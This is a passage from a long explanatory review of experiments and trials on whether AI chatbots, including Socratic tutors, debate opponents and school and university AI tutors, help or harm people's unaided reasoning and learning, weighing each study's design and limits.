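The study that attracted the most public attention is much smaller. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain waves of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Eighteen of them came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT. The researchers reported that the ChatGPT users had less strongly connected brain signals and were worse at quoting from their own essays, and that these differences did not fully disappear when they wrote without ChatGPT.

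Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study like this needs about 159 people. They also point out that the original paper describes one result from the fourth session in two places, with opposite directions. Weaker connections between brain signals could mean that people shifted their attention or were less motivated, without meaning that they thought less. Being able to quote a sentence is a poor measure of learning, and people may find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write. In the fourth session, people wrote on topics they had already covered, and no comparison group kept the same tool.

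Some of the alarm about the experiment did not come from the researchers. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, they ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb" or "brain rot". Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists were warning against reading too much into such a small experiment. The experiment is weak evidence about how people think after they stop using AI.

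### From minutes to years

None of these experiments lasted long enough to detect deskilling. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether their effect lasts even a few hours, but they warn that the effects of daily use could build up over months or years and be hard to reverse. This worry is reasonable, but we can't extrapolate from a six-point gap after one session to the effect of a year of daily use.

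The long-term effect depends on why the gap appears. If people are briefly reluctant to work after losing a tool, they may recover by the next morning, and the effect would never build up. Missed practice is more serious because it can add up. A pupil loses very little by missing one session, but a pupil who hands every exercise to an AI for three years may never learn fractions properly. An adult who learned them long ago has less to lose and may not mind the loss.

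Short experiments also take away people's usual choice of which tasks to give to an AI and what to do with the time they save. Outside the laboratory, some people will notice that they can no longer manage without it and start practising again, and others will notice and not care. A 15-minute session can't show how common either response is. To measure that, an experiment would have to assign people to different ways of using AI for months and test them some days after they last used it.

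Records of ordinary use cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of interactions on a mathematics learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. But the study did not assign students to use AI or go without it. It compares problems that are easier to hand to an AI with those that are harder, and supervised students with unsupervised ones, so its estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else changed differently between these groups.

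## Socratic questioning, debate practice and guided reflection

In the experiments with fractions and Othello, people who asked an AI for hints or explained their thinking to it did better on their own afterwards than people who asked it for answers. But the participants had chosen how to use the AI. Some researchers build chatbots that ask questions or argue back, to push every user to do the thinking. In theory, these chatbots should be the most likely to improve reasoning skill, but few studies have tested what users can do without them afterwards.

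### How a Socratic chatbot works

A Socratic chatbot is usually an ordinary language model with instructions, typically to withhold the answer, respond to what the user has just said and ask one question at a time. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, describe a writing tutor that chooses among six kinds of question. It can ask what pupils mean, what they are assuming, how they know, whose point of view they are taking, what would follow if they were right, or whether they are asking the right question. It can reword a question that a pupil doesn't understand, but it has instructions not to answer the question.

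In an invented example, someone reads that dog owners recover faster from heart attacks and asks a chatbot whether their father should get a dog.

| | Answer-giving chatbot | Socratic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | "The dog may not be the reason. People who are well enough to look after a dog may have been healthier to begin with." | "How might people with dogs have differed from people without them before the heart attack?" |
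| What the user has to do | Understand the explanation and decide whether to accept it | Think of an explanation |

If the user replies that dog owners have to be fit enough for daily walks, the Socratic chatbot might ask what comparison would show whether the dog itself makes a difference. Both conversations could lead to the same conclusion. In the Socratic one, the user finds the flaw herself, though the chatbot's questions direct her attention to it.

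The questions can also be annoying. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that questions writers about the logic of their arguments. One early user said the prototype "let me think for myself", but it sometimes asked about things users felt they had already covered.

### Twelve minutes on intellectual humility

Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested whether a Socratic chatbot can increase it. The study randomly assigned 400 American adults to talk with GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility or about something unrelated, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

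The humility chatbot taught three things: awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs when there is strong evidence against them. It wrote 20 to 40 words at a time and asked one open question in each reply. The conversation had three stages of about four minutes each:

1. Participants recalled the three ideas and explained intellectual humility in their own words.
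2. They applied the ideas to situations the chatbot gave them and analysed their own responses.
3. They came up with new examples of humility helping, or of its absence causing problems, and justified them.

Participants rated their agreement with six statements about themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7, before the conversation, immediately after it and 14 days later. The humility group's average rose by 0.26 points and the control group's by 0.07, a difference of 0.19 points (*g* = 0.46). The difference was still 0.19 points two weeks later (*g* = 0.41). Mahjabin and Baten report no detectable decay, but the 95% interval for the change in this difference over the two weeks runs from −0.09 to +0.09, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by about half.

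A bigger problem is that the questionnaire covered what the chatbot had just taught. The lesson included revising beliefs in response to evidence, and one of the six statements was "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." People who agree with this more strongly after the lesson may have become humbler, or they may just have learned that it is an admirable thing to say about oneself. The control group had no such lesson, so comparing the groups doesn't show which explanation is right. The two-week follow-up makes a passing mood unlikely, but participants could still have remembered the lesson.

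The debunking dialogue got people to doubt a belief they held without detectably raising their open-mindedness scores. The humility chatbot did not set out to change any particular belief, but its users' humility scores rose. The two studies used different questionnaires, but the contrast suggests that scores may change more when people discuss a trait than when they have occasion to use it.

Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire by arguing that behaviour is hard to interpret. Someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may dislike conflict, and someone who looks for more information may just be curious. This is a problem for a study that compares people's personalities, but it matters less in an experiment, because random assignment spreads curious people evenly across the groups. If the humility group later read more evidence against their own views, the conversation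 would have caused it, whether by making them humbler or more curious.

They also point out that people who score higher on these questionnaires tend to seek more information and evaluate arguments differently. But raising someone's score doesn't necessarily change what they do. People who say they exercise a lot are probably fitter than average, but a conversation that got more people to say so wouldn't make them fit. Mahjabin and Baten cite a five-week philosophy course that taught students about intellectual humility without reliably increasing it. It would be surprising if 12 minutes with a chatbot had achieved more, so the result needs a behavioural test before anyone treats it as a change in disposition.

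### A semester with a "thinking partner"

A standard critical-thinking test is harder to do well on just by remembering what a lesson praised. Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) used one in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, a pilot with 14 American undergraduates in a statistics course. For a semester, the students were supposed to think about each problem alone, discuss it with ChatGPT and then report how their thinking had changed. Before and after the course, they rated their own abilities and took the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which universities and employers use to test reasoning.

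| Measure | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Test: drawing conclusions (percentile) | 44 | 37 |
| Test: evaluating arguments (percentile) | 36 | 36 |
| Test: recognising assumptions (percentile) | 33 | 37 |
| Self-rating: choosing the right statistical test (1 to 3) | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Self-rating: understanding AI (0 to 60) | 34 | 52 |

No change on the critical-thinking test was statistically significant, but students' ratings of their own statistical ability rose on every question. With 14 students and no comparison group, the pilot could easily have missed a useful improvement in critical thinking. It does show that students can come to feel much more capable during a course without a statistically significant change in their test scores.

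The students also mostly didn't use ChatGPT to think through their answers. Most often, they pasted in finished answers and asked something like "are all of my answers correct?" ChatGPT often ended its replies by asking whether its explanation made sense, and students could say yes and move on. By an automated count, only about 12% of their 442 messages involved higher-order thinking. The flat scores are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to students who argued with the AI.

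Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fluency Without Evidence*, tried a stricter version in two graduate courses, where 20 students agreed to take part in the research. Students had to commit to a position and give their reasons before consulting the AI, which had instructions to reply only with questions. Their ratings of their own AI literacy rose, but their critical thinking, awareness of their own thinking and course knowledge did not. The transcripts were short, and students did not always follow the intended sequence.

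The critical-thinking scale in this study, which showed no noticeable improvement, was a self-report, and the only performance measure was three knowledge questions in one of the courses. The paper is therefore not quite right to argue that everything that improved was a self-report and everything that didn't was a measure of performance. The students did not become noticeably better critical thinkers, and they did not report that they had.

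### A Socratic tutor and an ordinary chatbot

Neither set of courses had a comparison group. Favero and colleagues randomly assigned 65 pupils at four Swiss secondary schools to either their Socratic tutor MAIKE or an ordinary educational chatbot. Each pupil wrote an essay alone on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then had about an hour to revise it with the assigned chatbot.

MAIKE first looks for weak points in the essay and picks a question about one of them. It discusses the pupil's reasoning in a "Think" mode, then helps plan a revision in a "Write" mode, without suggesting wording. The ordinary chatbot used the same language model, screen and modes, but had only a general tutoring prompt.

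The researchers left out three pupils who had barely attempted the task. Essays improved for 12 of the 30 remaining MAIKE users (40%) and 13 of the 32 pupils with the ordinary chatbot (41%). Three essays got worse with the ordinary chatbot and none with MAIKE. But among pupils whose essays improved, those with the ordinary chatbot improved on more of the graded qualities, an average of 2.1 compared with 1.3 for MAIKE users. The grading was rough, with only three possible marks for each quality, and the researchers dropped two of the five qualities because the teachers agreed on them no better than chance. The study could have missed a modest advantage for either chatbot.

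The conversations differed more than the essays. About 56% of pupils' messages to MAIKE discussed the ideas in their argument, compared with 44% of messages to the ordinary chatbot. The difference between pupils in the two groups was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.087). This measure also tends to overstate how much pupils were thinking, because a pupil who is asked about an idea will tend to write back about it.

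This was a demanding comparison, since the ordinary chatbot also had instructions not to supply answers or write any of the essay. The result suggests that, in an hour, MAIKE's elaborate design added little to a chatbot that already left the work to the pupil. We can't tell from this whether asking pupils questions works better than giving them answers. We also can't tell how well they would write the next essay alone, since they had their chatbot while revising this one.

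Other comparisons have favoured Socratic chatbots. Favero and colleagues cite one study in which language learners improved their use of evidence and counterarguments more with an assistant that only asked questions than with feedback from teachers and classmates. In another, a Socratic chatbot produced larger gains in critical thinking than a generic one.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) comes closer to testing questions against explanations. In this preregistered experiment, a Socratic tutor responded to mistakes with follow-up questions, while the comparison groups received only explanations. The tutor coached people to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors. On later questions that required applying what they had practised, the tutored group scored nine percentage points higher than the explanation groups (0.24 SD). The researchers had predicted no benefit, so they are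 unlikely to have searched for this result, but it only just reached significance (*p* = 0.048). It is evidence of near transfer within the subject people were learning and doesn't show that their reasoning improved in general.

Socratic tutoring could also change how people use other chatbots. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) reports a small study of graduate students learning programming, some with a tutor that asked questions and others with one that helped them write clearer prompts. When the students later worked with unrestricted AI, those who had used the Socratic tutor tended to use the AI more to understand the material, and to understand the material better. The researchers call their conclusions tentative, and differences in motivation may have contributed to the results. But they looked at what students did after the Socratic tutor was gone, which the humility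 experiment did not.

### AI as a debating opponent

A debating chatbot gives users objections to answer, as classmates did in Kuhn's training. *Enhance College Students’ Argumentation Skills and Critical Thinking through ChatGPT-assisted In-class Debates* compared debates that used ChatGPT with traditional class debates and regular lessons, among 60 Chinese college students. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group wrote essays with more counterarguments and better reasons, but did not do significantly better on tests of critical-thinking skill or disposition.

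The students may have learned to write better arguments, which is close to what they had practised, without improving at the more general reasoning that the tests measure. Or they may have improved slightly at that reasoning too, but 60 students were too few for the tests to show it. The study was also a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers did not randomly assign individual students, so the groups may have differed from the start.

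*More Correcting or Confounding?* (Brender, Perez and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI opponent called ArguBot in a graduate robotics course with 172 students. ArguBot always disagrees, arguing from the lecture material when a student's answer is wrong and defending a common misconception when the answer is right. This is a clever way to discourage deference, because a student who always gives in will swap right answers for wrong ones.

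Students could argue with classmates during lessons, with ArguBot after class, or both. The researchers found no significant difference between arguing with classmates and arguing with ArguBot in how often students corrected wrong answers or kept right ones. ArguBot may therefore be as useful as a classmate, or somewhat better or worse. Students chose whether to take part, so those who argued with an AI in their own time may have been unusually keen.

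They also enjoyed arguing with ArguBot less than arguing with a person. That could matter a great deal if the benefits take as long to appear as they did in Kuhn and Crowell's school, because few people will practise for a year or more with an opponent they find dull, even one that is available at any time.

Some research on AI debate practice measures only how students feel about it. Huang (2026), in *AI as a debate coach*, followed 48 learners of English who first prepared for debates with an instructor and then used chatbots to refine their arguments and rebuttals. Their confidence in their debating rose after each phase. Since it had risen before they used chatbots, more practice of any kind might explain the second increase. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill, as the Othello experiment showed.

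### Elite debaters and the AI that beat them

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive elite debaters were after AI coaching. After AI had proved more persuasive than the debaters, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Then they tried to persuade new people on the same issues.

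The debaters had picked up part of the AI's approach. Their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But they moved opinions only one percentage point further than before, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to +2.5).

The 54% increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation, from about three to between four and five, still far fewer than the AI made. The debaters may have understood why the AI was winning but been unable to type fast enough to copy it. A real improvement is also possible, since a gain of 2.5 points would have added about 30% to their original effect.

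The study had no comparison group of debaters who returned without the coaching tool. The coached debaters had also spent more time researching the issues, which might account for some of the extra claims. They were already among the best in the world at arguing, so novices might have more to learn. Even a clear gain in persuasiveness would not have shown better reasoning, because people can become more persuasive by supplying more facts without getting better at judging them.

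### ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning

Studies of AI thinking partners usually combine access to the AI with lessons in how to reason. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a substantial part in the study: of the 12 authors, two work there, one contributed while employed there and one was a paid contractor.

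The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to receive ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training was a short game with 12 two-choice questions and feedback. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold and say what would show that they were wrong. Students who didn't get the training played a similar game without teaching about reasoning. Everyone then wrote advice of up to 180 words on how the university's shop could attract more alumni.

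| Outcome, compared with students who had neither | ChatGPT only | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' score (1 to 5) | +0.86 | Slightly lower, if anything |
| Explaining why an idea would work | No clear gain | About +0.55 SD |
| Saying when an idea would fail | No clear gain | About +0.85 SD |
| Logical chain from cause to effect | About +0.45 SD | About +0.15 SD |
| Distance from other students' ideas | No clear change | Greater |

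Students who had both ChatGPT and the training got the higher marks that came with ChatGPT and the more varied ideas that came with the training. They also explained and questioned their ideas more than students who had only the training. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a reasoning skill even when they can use a capable AI.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers explicitly asked the trained students to use what they had learned, and the students did so in the same session. ChatGPT didn't stop them, which is encouraging, but following an instruction doesn't show that they had formed a habit. In the group that had both training and ChatGPT, some of the reasoning may have been ChatGPT's. The clearest evidence that students themselves reasoned differently comes from the group that had training but no AI, and their training was a short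 game rather than a conversation. There were also only 13 classes, so differences between classes could have affected the results more than the number of students suggests.

The marks in this study show that grades can be a poor measure of reasoning. Answers that explained mechanisms or described when an idea would fail tended to get lower marks, because graders were looking for standard marketing advice. A teacher who saw only the marks would have concluded that ChatGPT helped and the training was useless.

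In *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), OpenAI presents the two as complementary and says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". In the paper, Asirvatham and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that the experiment did not trace how students reached their answers. Students with access to ChatGPT could use it throughout the task, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether these students learned anything or only obtained better text.

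### A neutral partner can still have an influence

A thinking partner that takes no side still chooses which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether these choices affect what people consider important.

In one study, 200 American adults wrote advice about three real dilemmas. One person, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. After each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how similar they were to each, from 1 to 6. The researchers used these ratings to compare the weight participants gave to personal aims, such as success and independence, with the weight they gave to other people and to tradition.

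For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The instructions described the AI as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend", and mentioned no particular values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

After the conversations, people's priorities had shifted towards personal aims by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the reading group (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). The shift was similar for all three chatbots and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. The estimates are imprecise, so some of the difference may have remained, but there is no sign of a lasting change in values.

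The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading and could introduce new considerations, which the fixed text could not. These differences might explain the effect, so the result does not show that the chatbots have selfish values and passed them on. Ten minutes with a thoughtful friend might have had the same effect, but no group talked with a person.

A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision during it, such as whether to take the job. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed their advice. But people's advice shared more words and ideas with the messages their chatbot had sent them than with those it had sent someone else about the same dilemma. How much people liked or trusted the AI did not clearly predict how far their priorities moved, so those it influenced most may have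 had no particular reason to suspect it.

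## Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities

Most of the experiments described so far gave people an AI for an hour or less. Schools and universities have tried AI tutors for weeks or months, and in one case for two years. These trials tested students on a school subject rather than on reasoning in general, but they are the best experimental evidence on what people can do alone after using an AI for longer.

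### Plain GPT-4, hints or no AI

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes an influential early trial involving nearly a thousand high-school pupils, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in its final form in 2025. Some pupils practised maths with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version instructed to protect learning by giving hints without revealing the answer, and a third group practised without AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

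| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Baseline | Baseline |
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 giving hints | 127% more | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group had solved 30 of every 100 practice problems, the plain GPT-4 group would have solved about 44 and the hint group about 68. If the group without AI had then scored 30 marks in the exam, the plain GPT-4 group would have scored about 25.

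The lower exam scores meet the earlier definition of dependence, and missed practice is the most likely cause. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils copied answers from plain GPT-4 without fully understanding them, even when the answers were wrong.

Pupils in the hint group solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils without AI, but they did no better in the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Hints prevented most or all of the harm but didn't produce extra learning.

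Restricting an AI doesn't always help, either. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for a test with a textbook alone or with a textbook and an AI tutor. Some students with the tutor had to read on their own first, while others could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. The study restricted when students could use the AI, not whether it gave away answers, so the result doesn't contradict Bastani and colleagues. It does suggest that making an AI harder to use isn't enough to help students learn more from it.

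### Four later trials

Four larger trials from 2026 reached very different results.

| Trial | What the AI group had | What the comparison group had | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Gemini in half of their maths lessons | Ordinary maths lessons | Maths test by an outside company | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 2 years | Practice software with an AI tutor | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | School district's maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
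| One large US university | An AI tutor built into the course | The same courses without the tutor | Final grades | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | AI tools designed by their instructors | Classes without those tools | Mostly supervised exams | +0.32 |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Google, which makes Gemini, ran the trial with Fab AI. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature. Teachers introduced each lesson, set pairs of pupils to work with Gemini on a shared device, and then led a class discussion. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average. By Google's automated count, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2% contained direct solutions.

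Pupils presumably took the final test without Gemini, since they had it only in set lessons. About half the questions covered what classes had studied during the trial, and the rest covered broader maths. The 0.26 SD gain has a wide 95% interval, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google compares the gain to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, but this comparison makes it look large partly because pupils there usually progress slowly. Average scores in the ordinary classes hardly changed over the term.

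The gains also varied widely. Google estimates that pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started one below gained about 0.06 SD. The overall gain came entirely from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD; grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, so the difference between grades may not mean much, but it is a reason not to expect the same gain everywhere.

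The Tennessee trial was longer and tracked pupils' use of the tutor more closely. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose grades within 18 middle schools. In those grades, pupils who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. They could click to get help from its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

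Pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week but seldom messaged the tutor, Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of those with detailed records messaged it at least once, but the typical pupil did so in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

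The small gain in maths could therefore come almost entirely from the exercises. Oreopoulos and Low say that it resembles the gains from Khan Academy without AI, but they had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Instead, they compare their estimate of 0.007 SD per hour with a separate study of ordinary Khan Academy practice, which estimated a gain of about 0.005 SD per hour, or 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Students talked to Khanmigo too little for the trial to show that these conversations are useless.

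In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers to "anchor on" a larger gain of 0.14 SD. This is the estimated effect of a full year of participation, adjusted for the many pupils who left the remedial programme once they had improved. That effect is reasonable to estimate, but the method assumes that pupils who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice. If they did keep some, 0.14 is too high. The figure also measures the combined effect of the exercises and the tutor.

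Liu, Sweet and colleagues (a different Liu led the fractions experiments) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the US university in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 SD and not quite statistically significant. Students with the tutor were also 0.90 SD less active on the course website, and the estimated drop in grades was larger for students whose parents had not been to university.

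Final grades measure unaided ability less directly than an exam does. They can include homework, which students may do with any AI they like. They can also include marks for taking part online, which lower the grade of a student who takes part less even if she has learned just as much. The result gives serious cause for concern about how students may respond to a tutor, but it is weaker evidence that they learned less.

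*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning with a better outcome for this purpose, tests that students could not easily do with AI, mostly supervised exams on paper. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers compared how much results had changed from previous years in classes with and without the tools. The gain was 0.32 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. It could therefore be small, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI tutors generally damage university students' learning.

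### Why the results differ

The trials differed in how far someone organised pupils' use of the AI. In Sierra Leone, the lessons consisted of working with Gemini, and a teacher was there to keep pupils on task. In Tennessee, a supervisor oversaw the exercises, but pupils decided whether to ask the tutor anything. When Khan Academy made the tutor's chat window open automatically in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. LA School Report describes another AI tutor that students used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

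*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in India that tested supervision directly, though with practice software rather than an AI tutor. Supervised sessions raised the use of Khan Academy from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, more than in any of the four AI trials. So well-organised practice can have a large effect without an AI tutor. Some of the gain in Sierra Leone may therefore have come from planned lessons, computers and working in pairs, which the ordinary classes there may not have had.

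The amount of use explains at most part of the difference. Pupils in Tennessee averaged about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the second year, compared with 15 hours on Gemini in Sierra Leone. At Tennessee's rate of 0.007 SD an hour, 15 hours would have produced a gain of about 0.11 SD, less than half the gain Google found. The comparison is rough because the pupils and tests were different and the Tennessee pupils spent most of their time on exercises rather than conversation.

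Neither trial randomly assigned some pupils to more hours than others. Google reports that each extra hour with Gemini added 0.016 SD, but this figure essentially spreads the overall difference between the groups across the hours of use. It would be positive even if all the learning had happened in the first week, so it does not show that more use leads to more learning.

Much may also depend on what the tutor replaces. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Gemini replaced lessons from which pupils seem to have learned little. In Tennessee, many comparison pupils already had software that adapted to their level, so there was less room for improvement. At the US university, the tutor may have replaced readings and exercises that were more useful than it was. The fall in website activity fits this explanation, but students may also have visited the site less because the tutor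 answered questions they would otherwise have looked up there. No trial varied only what the tutor replaced, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of structure in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. They combined an AI tutor with a rule that pupils keep practising until they get three answers in a row right. The rule alone did not improve results on a later test. Results were most promising when the AI was part of the routine, but they were only marginally significant and mostly concerned the material pupils had practised. This modestly supports the idea that structure makes a tutor more useful, but it doesn't show that structure explains the gap between the results in Sierra Leone and at the US university.

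Differences between research teams are unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In the first, a little AI-powered maths practice seemed to help struggling middle-school pupils, while in the second, an AI assistant lowered college students' grades. The studies differed in age group, subject and tutor, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered.

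### Practising conversations with an AI patient

Medical students have to learn how to talk to patients, as well as facts about disease. An AI can play the patient as often as students like, and they still do all the talking that the exam will test. If people improve by practising the skill itself, AI tutoring should work well here.

Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, tested SimPatient with 50 students at a UK medical school. SimPatient is a chatbot instructed to play a patient who is reluctant to volunteer information. A coin toss assigned 22 of the students to use it, and the researchers asked them to complete at least ten sessions of 20 minutes or more. Both groups also had the usual teaching, so the chatbot was extra practice.

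Examiners scored everyone's communication skills at a practical exam station before and after. The AI group's scores rose by 11 points and the other group's by 6, but in the researchers' model the difference was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from −13.6 to +22.4. That is roughly −0.6 to +1.0 SD, so the effect could be anything from considerable harm to a large benefit. The students rated the simulator 7.6 out of 10.

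The paper calls this a one-year trial because the two exams were a year apart, but students had the simulator only for the last three months. The results section includes all 50 students in the main comparison, but the limitations section says the main analyses left out 13 who did not complete the programme. If those 13 were left out, dropout may have distorted even the 4.4 points.

Larger or more favourable studies disagree with one another. Wang and colleagues cite a trial with 56 students in which those who practised on GPT-simulated patients scored 87 in a practical exam, compared with 74 for those who used ordinary role play. In another, with 378 students, training with an AI patient improved students' ratings of their own skills less than training with actors did. A review they cite found that most studies of AI patients measure satisfaction or self-rated skill, and few use examiners.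 So it is still unclear whether an AI patient adds anything to ordinary training, even though practising with one closely resembles the test.

### Why reviews of ChatGPT in education report large gains

Meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education often report larger gains than any of these trials found, such as the average of 0.7 SD mentioned earlier. Human tutoring is among the most effective things schools do, and Oreopoulos and Low give about 0.3 SD as the average effect of tutoring programmes in randomised trials. It would be surprising if students learned more than twice as much from ChatGPT as from human tutors.

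The likely reason, as Yan and colleagues suspected, is that such averages include work done with AI. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, a reviewer would record plain GPT-4 as a large benefit using the practice scores but as harmful using the exam scores. If, hypothetically, six studies of work done with AI averaged a gain of 1.0 SD and four studies of unaided tests averaged 0.1 SD, a meta-analysis that weighted all ten equally would report 0.64 SD, which measures neither how well students do with AI nor how much they learn from it.

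Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used records from Chinese secondary schools to follow 26,811 students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework in 30% less time, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% in the high-school entrance exam and by 24% in the college entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

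Strömberg and colleagues compared changes among students who started using AI at different times, without randomly assigning its use. This removes fixed differences between students, but it doesn't correct for timing if students turned to AI just as they were starting to struggle or lose interest, because their exam scores would then have fallen anyway. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but homework scores were clearly a bad guide to how these students would do alone. Microsoft (2025), in a review of the evidence on generative AI and learning outcomes, likewise separates the productivity gains that industry wants from the needs of education.

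Even unaided tests can show very large effects when they closely match the teaching. In *Generative AI–Assisted Progressive-Disclosure Case-Based Learning for Clinical Reasoning in Occupational Medicine* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), teachers at a Chinese medical university used AI to help write a case of lead poisoning that revealed its clues in stages. Other classes received all the facts at once. Students taught with the staged case did far better at analysing a case (*d* = 1.51), but only a little better in the later final exam (*d* = 0.31). The classes were not randomised, and the advantage may have come from revealing the clues gradually. A broad review of "AI in education" could count this as a large success for AI, although the students never used it.

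Dropout can distort averages too. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested a science tutor called Medly on British pupils preparing for their GCSE exams, and found a gain of 0.33 SD over their usual revision. But about 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the second (33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group).

The randomised experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected showed a gain on average, as did the trial at 19 universities, and these criticisms don't imply that the true effect is zero. But the results range from clear gains to clear losses, so an average doesn't help a school much. The school needs to know which trials its own plans resemble.

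### Do better marks mean better reasoning?

A good maths exam requires some reasoning, because pupils have to work out which method suits a problem they haven't seen. Higher marks on new problems are evidence of near transfer, but they may also come from knowing more formulas, calculating faster or having had more practice with that kind of question. Google planned to analyse five areas of maths separately, which might have shown what the Sierra Leone pupils were better at, but the test had too few questions in each area.

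*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study that includes verbal and quantitative reasoning, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Because the tutoring was for the GRE, students may have learned to answer its questions without reasoning better elsewhere, such as about a news story or a medical decision.

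Lower marks are equally hard to interpret. The undergraduates with the AI tutor may have missed coursework, and the pupils who practised with plain GPT-4 may not have learned that part of the maths course. Neither result shows that people became worse at thinking about other things.

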